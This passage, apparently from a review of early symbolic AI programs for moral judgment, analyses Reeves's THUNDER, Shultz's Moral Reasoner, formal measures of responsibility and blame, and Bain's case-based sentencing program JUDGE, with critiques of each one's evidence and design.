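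Finally, the program tried to explain why a character thought a bad plan was acceptable. For a plan that was bad only for pragmatic reasons, it had two possible explanations: John may not know that old oil ruins engines, or he may know but care more about saving money now. For a plan that was ethically wrong, THUNDER inferred that the character considered their own value more important than the one they damaged, and saw the plan as the only way or the least demanding way to achieve it. It would infer from the robbery, for example, that John thinks his car matters more than the depositors' savings.

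Reeves based these inferences on the observation that people don't go out of their way to do wrong without a motive and a rationale. That is often true, but John might agree that the depositors' savings matter more than his car and rob the bank anyway, because he is desperate or weak-willed. THUNDER had no way to represent someone who acts against his own values, so it would change its record of John's beliefs to make sense of the robbery.

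### Belief conflict patterns

A belief conflict arises when something happens in a story that the reader thinks should not have happened. Reeves stored common conflicts as belief conflict patterns, each pairing an event with the reader's moral reasons for objecting to it. He divided them into four classes: good things happening to bad people, bad things happening to good people, good people doing bad things, and bad people doing good things.

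These classes are broad, so most of the work went into the individual patterns. A bully who gets an A on a test is a bad person enjoying a success, but this isn't very interesting because the grade has nothing to do with the bullying. An arrogant person winning the lottery is more interesting, since the money will give them more to be arrogant about. Reeves called this pattern Fuel-to-the-Fire. A coward receiving the Congressional Medal of Honor fits another pattern, because the medal is given for bravery, which a coward lacks.

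He also gave the example of Union Carbide announcing enormous profits after the gas disaster at its plant in Bhopal, India. This fits the pattern Undeserved-Resource, in which the wrongdoer gains something that could have prevented the harm. THUNDER could recognise the pattern only if it already represented the company's neglect of safety equipment as responsible for the disaster, a judgment the pattern did not show how to make.

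*Theme Construction from Belief Conflict and Resolution* (Reeves, 1992) divides the patterns into three types, depending on whether the reader objects to a plan, thinks a reward or punishment is undeserved, or finds that a character has violated the reader's expectations. The patterns still narrowed the program's search, which was now for events that might resolve the conflict.

### The rabbit story from start to finish

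The story about the rabbit and the dynamite has only four sentences. Reeves traced the program's reading of it as follows.

1. When the men capture the rabbit, it loses its freedom, a preservation value, so THUNDER forms a sympathetic assessment of the rabbit and a negative one of the men. The capture also creates a relationship between captor and captive. In the program's record of this relationship, captors should protect their captive's health and captives should try to escape.

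2. When they tie the dynamite to it, THUNDER uses M-Blow-Up and M-Sado-Pleasures to infer that they plan to blow it up for fun, and forms another negative assessment of them.

3. The men now stand to get something they want by harming an animal they should protect. This fits a belief conflict pattern called Taking-Advantage, in which someone abuses their power in a relationship to achieve a goal. The program also finds the matching pattern for the rabbit, Taken-Advantage-Of.

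4. The text ends with the rabbit under the truck and the fuse lit. The conflict is still unresolved, so THUNDER uses its active memory packets to infer the explosion, the rabbit's death and the loss of the truck.

5. THUNDER interprets the loss of the truck as a resolution of the conflict and looks for the lesson. Its stored reason not to take advantage of others is that they will want to retaliate. That doesn't fit, because the rabbit was only trying to get away.

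6. The program therefore traces the cause of the loss. The rabbit destroyed the truck by being underneath it, and it was there because it was fleeing. The men had also relied on the rabbit to carry the dynamite away from them. The plan itself had led to their loss.

THUNDER then printed the theme that taking advantage of people is wrong "because how you take advantage of them may result in a goal failure". The search for a cause is impressive for a program of this size, since it rejected revenge and found an explanation that fitted the story. But the theme gives the wrong kind of reason. By Reeves's own distinction, a bad result for the planner is a pragmatic reason, whereas THUNDER had judged the treatment of the rabbit to be wrong.

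By 1992 Reeves had the program analyze the story differently, using a pattern called Inhumane. A plan fits this pattern if it does permanent damage to someone's health, the damage is an essential part of the plan, and the damage matters more than what the planner gains. THUNDER ranked the rabbit's health above the hunters' entertainment, so rule E-4 applied and the plan was wrong even without the special relationship between captor and captive.

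THUNDER found the lesson by comparing its own objection to the plan with the one the hunters would have after the explosion. Both objections were that the plan sacrificed something for entertainment, the rabbit's health in THUNDER's case and the truck in the hunters'. Where the objections differed, the program substituted a more general term that covered both. THUNDER and the hunters became "you", and the damage to health and the loss of possessions became "bad things".

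This produced an ethical theme about not harming others for entertainment. THUNDER also printed a warning against playing with dynamite, and a more general theme that you should not cause bad things to happen to others because you would not like them to happen to you. The general theme resembles the Golden Rule and is a better moral than the 1988 version. But the reason THUNDER printed for the entertainment theme was that "your entertainment is less important than bad things happening to you". The program had combined the rabbit's death with the loss of the truck, so its explanation of why killing the rabbit was wrong left out the rabbit.

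The method also depends on how the story ends. Reeves noted that if the hunters had blown up the rabbit, had a good laugh and gone home, the story would have had a "negative resolution", which supports the planner's belief rather than the reader's. This is a plausible account of how stories persuade people, but it would be a poor way to decide what is right, because the ending can depend on chance, such as which way the rabbit runs.

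THUNDER drew a different kind of lesson from another story, *Four O'Clock*. Oliver Crangle, a political fanatic, casts a spell to shrink every evil person in the world to two feet tall, and shrinks himself. THUNDER judged that Oliver was punishing people who had done nothing to deserve it. It then identified his mistaken belief that they were evil, and searched for the step at which he could have avoided his own punishment. It found that he should have evaluated himself first, and printed the theme "you should judge yourself before judging others".

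### Where the rules run out

Suppose John robs the bank to pay for a friend's operation. Rule E-1 supports the plan because it helps the friend, and E-2 opposes it because it harms the depositors and endangers the employees. Giving ethical reasons precedence doesn't settle the conflict, since both reasons are ethical. Rule E-3 adds some support, because the friend's health is more important than the depositors' money. But the employees' health is also at stake, so THUNDER would have to compare the friend's health with theirs.

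Reeves's papers do not give a rule for choosing between ethical reasons. He explains the original verdict by saying that the robbery was wrong because there was an ethical objection to it, which suggests that one objection might be enough to make a plan wrong. If so, THUNDER would also judge it wrong for a man to break his neighbour's window to escape from a fire. If E-3 could override the objection instead, the program would accept the broken window, but it might also allow anyone to take a stranger's savings to pay for medical treatment. Later programs weighed such reasons in other ways.

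The fixed ranking causes trouble even when it gives a clear answer. If John marries for love, knowing that this will embarrass his parents in front of their neighbours, E-4 makes the marriage wrong, because their social esteem is a preservation value, which outranks love. A programmer could move love above social esteem, but then E-3 would support a man who wins a woman's love by spreading a humiliating rumour about his rival. People's judgements of these cases depend on more than how the values are ranked.

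A ranking also can't show how much more important one value is than another. Suppose one plan takes five dollars from each of ten thousand depositors, and another breaks one employee's arm. The injury damages a more important value, but the theft affects far more people. Reeves included both considerations among his factors but gave no formula for combining them. If health always came first, a bruise would outweigh any number of lost savings accounts. To avoid this, the program would need a number for how much each harm counts, and somebody would have to justify those numbers.

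If the two men had shot the rabbit for sport, they would have caused it the same permanent harm for entertainment, and all three conditions of the Inhumane pattern would hold. THUNDER would therefore judge shooting the rabbit wrong for the same reason as using the dynamite. Some readers would agree, but many who accept hunting would still be disgusted by the dynamite. The 1988 version could explain part of this difference, because the men had captured the rabbit and so had a duty to protect it. The later version used a simpler reason but could not make this distinction.

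Reeves drew the values from Rokeach's research but chose the ranking himself. His papers report no survey or other evidence that readers would put the values in THUNDER's order, and they do not explain why a rabbit's health should count alongside a person's. He could fairly reply that the order was only one setting, which anyone could replace. That is a good answer for a model of readers, who differ, but it is much less reassuring for a program meant to give advice, because the same eight rules would work just as smoothly with the white supremacist's values.

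### The evidence from the papers

The evidence for THUNDER consists of worked examples. Reeves argued that the program's data structures were useful because they could produce value judgments and helped identify the steps in making them. The 1988 paper reports that THUNDER had about 4,800 lines of code, not counting its knowledge representation system, and took 327 seconds of processor time to read the rabbit story and print the themes with a full record of its steps. These figures show that the whole process ran on a computer.

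THUNDER's reading of the rabbit story doesn't show how well the process would work on a story that Reeves had not prepared for. The memory packets for the rabbit story included one about enjoying the deaths of animals and another about revenge, which suggests that he knew what the program would need. Many of the shorter examples, such as the cowardly medal winner, illustrate what a pattern can represent, and Reeves does not report that THUNDER read them. The program also did not learn from its reading. It could construct a theme but did not store it, so the rabbit story had no effect on how it judged Oliver Crangle.

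None of Reeves's three papers on THUNDER compares the program's judgments or themes with those of human readers. The 1992 paper refers readers to Reeves's 1991 dissertation for the language parser, the inference rules, the judgment rules and the complete set of belief conflict patterns. It does not mention a comparison with human readers in the dissertation, though the dissertation may still contain one.

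Such a test would have been fairly simple to design. Reeves could have asked people to rank the values, given THUNDER each person's ranking, and checked whether its verdicts on new stories matched that person's. He would have had to decide which readers to ask, because THUNDER had only one reader's values at a time. *Social Story Frames* (2025), a framework for describing how people receive stories told in online forums, makes this choice by asking what many readers from a particular forum would think a story's moral was.

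Other researchers did little to fill the gap in the following years. Mueller (2000) wrote that, with some exceptions, researchers had done little work on in-depth story understanding in the previous decade and had concentrated on easier tasks, such as extracting information from texts.

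## Deciding who is to blame for a harm

THUNDER evaluated an action only as part of a plan, so its rules did not suit unplanned harm, such as a crash caused by a truck left unlit on a highway. Moral Reasoner could handle such cases because it started from the harm and worked out whether a particular person, the accused, was to blame. Shultz also compared Moral Reasoner's verdicts with decisions that people had actually made. Reeves's papers on THUNDER include no such comparison.

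### From cause to punishment

Shultz and Schleifer's 1983 theory divides the judgment of a harm into four decisions. Each depends on the one before it, so a person who did not cause the harm needs no excuse, and punishment is considered only if the person is to blame.

1. Cause: did the accused's behaviour bring about the harm?
2. Responsibility: if so, does the accused have an excuse?
3. Blame: if there is no excuse, did the act do more harm than good to the victim, and did the accused lack a justification?
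4. Punishment: if the accused is to blame, what should happen to them?

People use the word "responsibility" more loosely than it is defined in Moral Reasoner. Malle (2021) lists causality, obligation, the capacity to make moral decisions and deserving blame among its meanings. In Moral Reasoner, a responsible person has caused a harm and has no excuse for it, but may still deserve no blame.

The theory includes three tests for causation. The first is whether the accused produced the harm directly, as when one person pushes another over. The second, a standard test in law, is whether the harm would not have happened without the accused's behaviour. The third is whether that behaviour distinguishes the situation from a normal one in which no harm results. The computer scientist James Wogulis later translated the program's rules into formal logic. In the version printed in *An approach to repairing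 and evaluating first-order theories containing multiple concepts* (Wogulis, 1994), passing any one test is enough.

In an excuse, the accused admits causing a harm but denies responsibility for it, as when a man breaks his neighbour's window because he tripped. The program accepted four excuses: the harm was an accident, someone or something forced the accused to act, the accused could not have foreseen any harm, or an unforeseeable event intervened between the act and the harm. In a justification, the accused accepts responsibility but denies that the act was wrong, as when a man breaks the window to escape from a fire.

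The program accepts a justification only if three conditions hold, which it checks in order. The harm must achieve some goal, the goal must matter more than avoiding the harm, and there must be no less harmful way of achieving it. It accepts the man's justification in the fire case if the window was his only way out, but not if he could have used the door. Reeves's papers give no rule for settling this case. Moral Reasoner gives a clear answer, but only because the programmer has already entered whether the goal outweighs the harm, which is the hardest part of the moral question.

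The program could also blame people for harm that someone else caused. Shultz says this vicarious responsibility applies when the accused was the perpetrator's superior or could have prevented the harm. Wogulis's version requires both rank and control but does not require the perpetrator to be at fault, so an employer with control over a worker could be guilty of harm the worker caused purely by accident.

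Punishment was proportional to the net harm, reduced by any restitution the perpetrator had made and by how much they had suffered from causing it. Shultz's tests covered only the decision about blame, so they provide no evidence on whether people set punishments this way.

### Intention, recklessness and negligence

Most of the program's detail concerned the accused's state of mind. A harm was accidental only if the accused had not intended it and had been neither reckless nor negligent. Recklessness meant acting without due care when harm was highly foreseeable, and negligence meant doing so when harm was less foreseeable.

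To judge intention, the program compared the accused's plan with the outcome where possible. If the plan was known and included the harm, and the harm came about as planned, this was strong evidence of intention. When the plan was unknown, as it often is, the program checked for three weaker signs: the accused had benefited from the harm, the accused had been monitoring their own actions, or no outside cause could explain what happened. Any one of these was enough, provided that the accused had been neither reckless nor negligent.

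This proviso makes sense for a careless driver. He is monitoring his actions because he is watching the road, but that doesn't show he meant to crash. However, the standard for weak evidence is very low. Under the rules, a person who does harm while taking due care, with no outside cause to explain it, counts as having intended the harm, even if they gained nothing.

### Lynch v. Fisher

Shultz's main example is a Louisiana lawsuit, *Lynch v. Fisher*. In his summary, the accused negligently caused a collision that trapped another man in his car. The plaintiff, Lynch, saw the collision and went to help. He found a pistol on the car's floor and handed it to the injured man, who was delirious from the shock and shot Lynch.

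The accused was responsible, according to the program's rule, if all five of these conditions held:

- He caused the harm.
- The harm was not an accident.
- His action was voluntary.
- The harm was foreseeable.
- There was no intervening cause.

Shultz coded the accused as negligent, careless and under no external force. He rated the foreseeability of the harm as "low" and recorded that something else had contributed to it in a way the accused could not have foreseen. The program then reasoned as follows.

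1. Lynch would not have been shot without the collision, so the accused caused the harm.
2. There was no known plan to hurt anyone, and the accused's negligence ruled out weaker evidence of intention. He therefore did not intend the harm, but negligence also meant that it was not an accident.
3. Nobody forced him to act, so his action was voluntary.
4. The harm was foreseeable, because the program counted even low foreseeability. Shultz explains that negligent driving could be expected to cause serious harm of some kind.
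5. The shot was an unforeseeable contribution, so there was an intervening cause. The accused was not responsible and therefore not to blame.

The court reached the opposite conclusion. Hardy (1947), the judge who wrote the appeal opinion in *Lynch v. Fisher*, agreed that no driver could have foreseen the shooting. But he held that an intervening act breaks the chain of causes only if it is voluntary and the person who does it is responsible for their actions. The collision had made the man who fired temporarily insane. Hardy also rejected the idea that a negligent person is liable only for results they could have expected.

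Moral Reasoner could not represent the first of these arguments. Its features recorded whether another contribution had occurred and whether the accused could have foreseen it, but not who made the contribution or whether the accused had caused that person's state of mind. A programmer could add a feature to get the court's answer, but that feature would need a value in every other case and might change some verdicts that had been right.

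The program may not have needed correcting, however. Shultz records the verdict as "guilty", but this was a civil suit about who should pay for Lynch's injuries, and the 1947 ruling only allowed his claim to go to trial. In the final judgment, Hardy (1949), again in *Lynch v. Fisher*, ordered the owners of a badly parked truck and their insurer to pay Lynch $2,735. He cleared the man who had fired the pistol. Lynch had not sued the truck's driver, whose negligence had started the chain of events.

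An ordinary person could easily agree that a rescuer deserves compensation without thinking the truck driver was morally to blame for a pistol shot. Moral Reasoner was supposed to model ordinary people's judgments, so the difference between its verdict and the court's may even count in its favour. For the same reason, the match between its verdicts and those of courts in other cases is only indirect evidence that it models those judgments correctly.

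### Agreement with real decisions

Shultz ran the program on two sets of cases. The first contained 95 cases from five centuries of English and American law, taken from *Causation in the Law*, a 1959 book by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré. Shultz chose the cases that the book described most fully. The program agreed with the court's final decision in 84 per cent of them.

These were difficult cases, in which only 61 per cent of appeals failed. Shultz found that the program agreed with the final decision more often than the initial decision did. But the program had an advantage over the first judges because it worked from short descriptions in a book about causation, published after the courts had finished, while the judges had to decide which facts mattered.

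The second set contained 58 cases that anthropologists had recorded in traditional cultures without a written legal system. The largest source was Leopold Pospisil's 1958 study of the Kapauku Papuans. In a typical case, a person had stolen someone else's pig and either had or had not made restitution. The program's decision matched the actual one in 97 per cent of the cases in this set.

Interpreting either score requires knowing how often the accused was guilty. If courts had convicted in 84 per cent of the legal cases, a program that always printed "guilty" would have done as well as Moral Reasoner. Shultz does not give the share of guilty verdicts. He reports that 84 per cent was far above chance, but his statistic matches the result of comparing 80 agreements and 15 disagreements with an even split. This shows that the program did better than a coin toss, a low standard if most of the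 accused were guilty.

Shultz first ran the simulations without reference to the real decisions, which guards against choosing feature values to produce the right verdict. He then used the results to improve the rules, but he does not report a score on new cases, so the two percentages may overstate how well the program would do on them.

### Damaging the rules

Shultz also tested which rules the program needed. He reversed the output of the rules leading up to the decision about blame, one rule at a time, so that "true" became "false" and vice versa. He then ran all the cases again. The table gives the proportion of verdicts that agreed with the real decisions.

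| Rule reversed | Legal cases | Traditional cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | .84 | .97 |
| Intention | .82 | .29 |
| Weak evidence of intention | .82 | .38 |
| Average of the rules that made a significant difference in that set | .35 | .17 |

In the legal cases, reversing any of the rules about causation, accident, foreseeability, voluntariness, intervening causes or justification greatly reduced agreement. Reversing a rule about the accused's state of mind made almost no difference. This surprised Shultz, because intention seems central to blame, but he found that the rules about mental states could substitute for one another.

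For example, the intact program finds that a negligent driver did not intend the harm he caused, but that the harm was not an accident because he was negligent. Reversing the intention rule makes the program find that he did intend it. The harm still does not count as an accident, and the verdict stays the same, because any one of intention, recklessness or negligence is enough to rule out an accident.

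A pig thief, by contrast, is neither reckless nor negligent, so only his intention rules out an accident. With the intention rule reversed, the program classifies the theft as an accident and clears him of blame. Most of the traditional cases were like this, which is why agreement fell to .29. Reversing the rule for weak evidence lowered agreement slightly less, presumably because a few cases had strong evidence.

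In the pig case, reversing the recklessness rule makes the program classify the thief as reckless. This prevents it from using weak evidence to conclude that he intended the theft, but it also rules out an accident, so he is still to blame. The program reaches the right verdict with a wrong account of the thief's state of mind, and Shultz's test misses the error because it scores only the verdict. Shultz acknowledged this limitation, since the program could decide that someone was to blame by several routes. He suggested asking ordinary people to read short versions of the legal cases and comparing their intermediate decisions with the program's.

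The experiment also gives a rough idea of how many of the accused were guilty. Reversing a rule that blame depends on clears everyone the intact program would have blamed, so most of the remaining agreement with the real decisions should come from acquittals. That agreement averaged .35 in the legal set and .17 in the traditional set, which suggests that always answering "guilty" might have scored around two thirds on the legal cases and over four fifths on the traditional ones. These estimates are crude, because a reversed rule can also convict people the program had previously cleared. If they are about right, Moral Reasoner did beat a constant guess on both sets, but its 97 per cent is less impressive than it looks.

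### Is the model universal?

Shultz concluded from the second set that his model has "a large degree of cultural universality". He accepted that cultures differ in how serious they consider a harm and in what they think justifies it, but he claimed that they apply the same rules to those values.

The claim is plausible for the simplest rules, since few people anywhere would blame someone for a theft he had nothing to do with. But the traditional cases hardly tested the more complicated rules. When the rules for recklessness and negligence were reversed, agreement on those cases stayed at about 97 per cent. Since the program does equally well with these rules backwards, its success doesn't show that people in those cultures use them.

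The way cases were entered into the program may also have hidden differences in moral reasoning. An anthropologist had already described each dispute in terms Western readers would understand, and someone then had to translate the description into Shultz's features. Suppose a community holds people liable for bad luck because it attributes bad luck to ill will. A coder might enter the harm as intended, and the program's verdict would then match the community's without showing that the community thinks about bad luck differently.

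Other psychologists have made a similar distinction between values and the way people combine them. Hommers and Anderson's *Moral Algebra of Harm and Recompense* proposes that people combine the harm done with the recompense made for it by a kind of algebra. The values people give to each change with age and culture, but on this view the method of combining them stays the same.

More recent evidence gives Shultz some support. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development*, most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong, but they differ over whether people may use force to defend their honour or when an authority orders it. The disagreement about honour fits his account, because it concerns which goals outweigh a harm. The disagreement about orders is harder to classify, because some people may think a good cause justifies the violence, while others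 may think the order excuses the person who carried it out. If cultures disagree about that, they disagree about the rules as well as the values.

### The rules as a test for machine learning

Wogulis instead used Moral Reasoner as a realistic test for A3, a program he had written to repair faulty sets of rules using examples. He did not try to make Moral Reasoner agree with the remaining court decisions. As he pointed out, the judges might have been wrong, and reducing a case to a few features almost certainly leaves out something relevant.

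Instead, he treated Shultz's rules as correct and used them to generate 202 artificial cases. When he filled in the features at random, about 90 per cent of the accused were found not guilty, because someone is to blame only if several conditions hold together. He kept 100 of these. He then worked out 17 combinations of features that lead to a guilty verdict and generated six cases of each, giving another 102.

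Wogulis corrupted the rules by randomly adding or deleting conditions and whole clauses, then used A3 to repair them with 100 of the cases. One change reduced the rules' accuracy to about 88 per cent, and eight reduced it to about 72 per cent. After A3's repairs, accuracy on the other 102 cases was above 96 per cent at every level of damage.

But A3 usually did not restore the original rules. The repaired rules were more edits away from Shultz's than the damaged rules had been. Wogulis suggested that many different rule sets might give almost the same verdicts. The rules people use may likewise differ from Shultz's.

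The rules and artificial cases became a public dataset called *Moral Reasoner*, credited to Shultz and Daley (1994). DL-Learner's *Learning Examples*, a list of test problems for a program that learns definitions of concepts, includes a version rewritten in OWL, a language for describing categories and how they relate. A high score on this dataset is not evidence of moral judgment, because Shultz's rules produced the labels. A learner can get all 202 cases right without seeing any decisions made by people.

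### Credit and blame between characters

Wenji Mao and Jonathan Gratch, at the University of Southern California, returned to the psychology of blame in the 2000s. They were working on virtual humans, simulated characters that people can talk to, for example in military training. The program has to determine whom a character should be angry with when something goes wrong and whom it should thank when something goes well.

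Like Shultz, Mao and Gratch based their model on psychological theories of how people attribute responsibility. It assigned blame based on who caused an outcome, whether they intended and foresaw it, and whether someone had coerced them. Unlike Shultz's model, it inferred these facts from the characters' plans and from what they said to each other. If a sergeant orders a soldier to do something harmful and the soldier objects before obeying, the conversation is evidence that the soldier did not want the outcome and acted under pressure, so some or all of the blame moves to the sergeant. In Moral Reasoner, a programmer would have had to enter the external force by hand.

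### Degrees of responsibility

Moral Reasoner's answer about blame was always yes or no. This is a problem when many people contribute to one outcome. Suppose a committee of eleven votes unanimously for a harmful policy. The policy would have passed even without any one member's vote, so each member fails the but-for test.

In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a definition that handles such cases by degrees. They first ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on this person. If the smallest number of changes is *k*, then:

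degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

In the unanimous vote, five other members would have to switch sides to make the result 6–5. Any remaining supporter's vote would then be decisive. So *k* is 5, and each member has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, each of the six supporters would have a *k* of 0 and a degree of responsibility of 1. Someone who did not cause the outcome has a degree of 0. The degrees do not have to add up to 1, because they are not shares of a fixed amount.

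Chockler and Halpern defined blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have given what they believed before acting. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen in which one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. Only the marksman with the live bullets causes the death, so he has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But before firing, each had a one in ten chance of having the live bullets, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

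This definition is more precise than Shultz's tests for causation, but it leaves out most of what came after causation in his theory. Under it, a marksman's degree of blame is the same whether he volunteered or was threatened with death.

Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner addressed part of this gap in 2018. Their definition compares what the agent did with each alternative the agent had. Let *p* be the probability of the harm given what the agent did, *q* the probability given the alternative, and *c* the extra cost of the alternative to the agent. Then, if the alternative would have made the harm less likely:

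degree of blameworthiness = (*p* − *q*) × (*N* − *c*) / *N*

The number *N* is larger than any of the costs and controls how much they count. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest result across all the alternatives.

Suppose leaving the truck unlit on the highway gives a 30 per cent chance of a crash, and putting out flares would reduce this to 5 per cent. If the flares cost 1 and *N* is 100, the driver's blameworthiness is 0.25 × 0.99, or about 0.25. If the only way to get the same reduction would have cost him 80, his blameworthiness falls to 0.25 × 0.20, or 0.05. The formula lets the cost of avoiding harm reduce blame gradually, where Moral Reasoner would require a yes or no answer about external force or justification. Someone still has to choose *N*, and the formula gives no basis for the choice.

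Halpern and Meir Friedenberg later extended this work to groups, partly with autonomous agents in mind. Suppose two people could have prevented the crash by pushing the truck off the road together, but neither could have moved it alone. Considered separately, neither is to blame for failing to move it. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) first assign blame to the group, then divide it using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each member adds across all the orders in which the group could form. In this example, each person gets half the blame.

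## Judging a new case by remembered ones

Moral Reasoner applied the same rules to every case and made no use of the cases it had already judged. Bain thought that sentencing judges work differently. One of the Connecticut judges he interviewed for JUDGE gave him two different answers about the same offender, six weeks apart.

### A judge who changed his mind

The offender was a sixteen-year-old boy with no record who had molested two children while babysitting. Bain had adapted the case from a real one that was new to the judge. The children had told their mother, and they needed no treatment beyond talking to her. The judge had to say what sentence he would give and whether he would grant the boy youthful offender status, which meant not treating him as an adult.

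In the first interview, the judge first said he would feel strongly against granting the status, then changed his mind as he spoke. He said he might grant it after all, because the boy had no record and the children had no severe trauma. He would then give a suspended sentence of three years, with psychiatric treatment throughout the probation. If he denied the status, he would still suspend the sentence, but with five years of probation and treatment.

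Six weeks later, the judge found the facts familiar but could not remember what he had said about them. This time he insisted that the boy was an adult ("He's not a kid") and refused him youthful offender status. He proposed a suspended sentence with at least five years of probation, and complained that young offenders walk out of juvenile court laughing. His only explanation was that he had presided over an agonizing juvenile case in the meantime, but he gave no details.

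Bain concluded that how much weight a judge gives to a feature of a case, such as the offender's age, depends on the judge's experience of similar cases. He also called the second sentence substantially harsher than the first ones. It was harsher than the three years, but the judge had already suggested five years of probation if he treated the boy as an adult. The boy's status and the judge's attitude to him changed most clearly.

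One judge's two answers are weak evidence for a general claim about experience. This judge had reversed himself within a single answer in the first interview, before he heard the agonizing case, so he might have answered differently the second time anyway. A better test would be to ask many judges the same question twice, with only some of them having dealt with a related case in between.

Bain had a reason to expect past cases to matter. Judges get little feedback and the law leaves them a lot of room, but they can at least try to treat new offenders in line with earlier ones.

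### Five stages

JUDGE handled murder, manslaughter and assault. It worked out how heinous a crime was by comparison with other crimes, then turned the difference into a longer or shorter sentence. It did this in five stages:

1. **Interpretation.** The program labels each violent act in the fight, inferring why the person did it and how far it was justified.
2. **Retrieval.** It searches its memory for crimes with similar features, including the statute violated, who started the fight, the acts and their results, and the labels from the first stage.
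3. **Comparison.** It looks for differences between the old crime and the new one, starting with the last act of each and working backwards.
4. **Adjustment.** It takes the sentence from the old crime and raises or lowers it to match the differences.
5. **Generalization.** If two similar crimes call for similar sentences, it stores a rule that it can apply to later crimes directly.

The first crime Bain gave JUDGE was a fictitious murder. Ted slashed at Al with a knife, Al slashed back, and Ted then stabbed Al several times and killed him. JUDGE labelled Ted's first slash an unprovoked violation and Al's reply self-defence with equal force. It labelled the stabbing escalated retaliation, meaning that Ted used more force than Al had and was not under a threat that could make it self-defence. The program inferred from this that Ted intended to kill Al, which ruled out an accident.

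These labels already contain much of the judgment. Ted's lawyer might say that a man who has just cut you and is still holding a knife is a threat. Bain's paper does not explain why Al could claim self-defence after one slash while Ted could not, though the reason may be that Ted started the fight.

JUDGE had no earlier crimes to compare with Ted's, so it used a few starting rules that Bain had supplied and set a sentence of 40 to 50 years in prison.

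In the second killing, Randy hit Chuck with his fists several times and Chuck hit him back. Randy then slashed at Chuck with a knife, Chuck slashed back, and Randy stabbed him several times and killed him. JUDGE retrieved Ted's crime and compared the two stabbings. Ted and Randy had both meant to kill, had succeeded, and were responding to a knife cut. The program found no substantial difference there, so it went back a step and compared their earlier slashes. Ted's was unprovoked, whereas Randy's came after Chuck had hit him hard, so JUDGE rated Ted's crime "somewhat worse".

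The program needed only one notable difference, so it stopped comparing at this point. It therefore never took into account that Chuck, whose provocation made Randy's slash look less bad, was hitting Randy because Randy had hit him first.

JUDGE then gave Randy the same sentence as Ted, 40 to 50 years, and formed a rule from what the two crimes had in common. The rule sets that sentence for murders in which the offender starts a fight, retaliates against a knife slash with greater force, and intentionally stabs the victim to death.

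In the third killing, David started a fight with Tim. They traded blows, David knocked Tim to the ground, and Tim stabbed David several times, killing him. JUDGE found the new rule and checked it against the facts. The rule did not match in two places, because the victim had started this fight and Tim was responding to a knockdown rather than a knife slash. The program reduced the sentence slightly for the first difference and increased it moderately for the second. It sentenced Tim to 45 to 50 years and stored another rule for crimes like his.

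| Offender | Who started the fight | What he was responding to when he stabbed | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ted | Ted | A knife slash | 40–50 years |
| Randy | Randy | A knife slash | 40–50 years |
| Tim | David, the victim | Being knocked down | 45–50 years |

### Are the three sentences consistent?

Bain's standard was that differences in sentence should correspond to differences in heinousness. Ted's and Randy's sentences do not meet this standard, because JUDGE rated Ted's crime somewhat worse but gave both men the same sentencing range.

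JUDGE adjusted Tim's sentence for a difference that it described as slight. This weakens one reply Bain could make, that a range of ten years leaves room for a small difference, so a court might give Ted 48 years and Randy 43. Tim's and Randy's cases came out differently because they went through different stages. The program adjusted an existing rule for Tim, but it was forming a rule when it copied the older sentence for Randy.

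The rule also carries the problem into later cases, because it lists only the features that the two crimes share and leaves out the difference JUDGE had just found. When a later crime matches a stored rule, the program usually skips the detailed comparison. An offender whose crime was exactly like Randy's would then get 40 to 50 years, even though JUDGE had earlier rated such a crime less serious than Ted's.

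Tim's sentence follows from the reasons the program gave, because a moderate increase should outweigh a slight reduction. Many people would find it odd, though, that Tim, whom David had attacked, faces a higher minimum than Ted, who started the fight by slashing at a man who was peaceful and perhaps unarmed. JUDGE set Tim's minimum higher because he went from a fistfight to a fatal stabbing in one step, while Ted and Randy were responding to a knife with a knife.

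This reason leads to a worse result in a case that Bain does not discuss. Suppose Tim had got up and slashed at David with a knife, and David had slashed back before Tim stabbed him to death. Under the rule as Bain prints it, the moderate increase would no longer apply, because Tim would be responding to a knife slash, as the rule requires. Only the slight reduction would be left, so Tim would get a shorter sentence even though he had made one more knife attack.

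The fault arises because JUDGE measures escalation by comparing the offender's force with the last harm done to him, even if he brought that harm on himself. Bain could have fixed this by making the program trace the fight back to its start before deciding how much force was a response and how much was provocation.

### What memory contributes

Memory made JUDGE consistent in a way the Connecticut judge was not, because he had forgotten his first answer by the second interview. If someone had given JUDGE the same crime twice, it would presumably have retrieved the first case and repeated the sentence.

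The program could also form its own rules. Bain had to tell it that using a knife in response to being knocked down made a crime worse, and roughly by how much, but he did not have to decide in advance how much prison time to add. Each rule stayed linked to the crimes it came from, so a user could trace Tim's sentence of 45 to 50 years back through Randy's to Ted's.

However, the sentences can be traced back only as far as the starter rules. If those rules had given Ted four to five years instead of 40 to 50, JUDGE would have made all the same comparisons. Randy would have got four to five years too, and Tim a little more. These sentences would be as consistent with one another as the ones in Bain's paper, and nothing in the program could show which set was closer to what the men deserved.

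A simplified version of the program, described in Riesbeck and Schank's *Micro JUDGE*, shows this dependence clearly. It starts with no cases. The user gives it a fight and the sentence for that fight, and it creates sentences for the next two fights by adapting what is in its memory. Whoever picks the first sentence therefore sets the general level of the later ones.

The order of the cases also matters. Suppose JUDGE had been given Tim's case first and the starter rules had set his sentence at 40 to 50 years. (Bain's paper does not print these rules, so this is only an illustration.) If the program had then adapted Tim's sentence for Ted, it would have added a little because Ted started the fight and taken off rather more because he was responding to a knife. Ted would probably have received less for the same crime than the 40 to 50 years he got when his case came first.

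Human judges are also influenced by the cases they hear first, but a higher court can overturn their sentences and a legislature can change the sentencing range. JUDGE stored its own sentences as precedents, and no one overruled them. A cautious user could have filled its memory with sentences that several judges had reviewed, then run the same crimes in many different orders to see how much the results changed, but Bain's paper reports no such experiment.

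JUDGE also does not really model what happened to the Connecticut judge. By Bain's account, one agonizing case changed how much an offender's youth mattered to the judge. In JUDGE, a new case can add a sentence or a rule to memory, but the paper describes no way for it to change a feature's general importance. The program shows how someone might keep sentences consistent with earlier ones, which is easier to explain than a change of attitude.

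### The 55 cases

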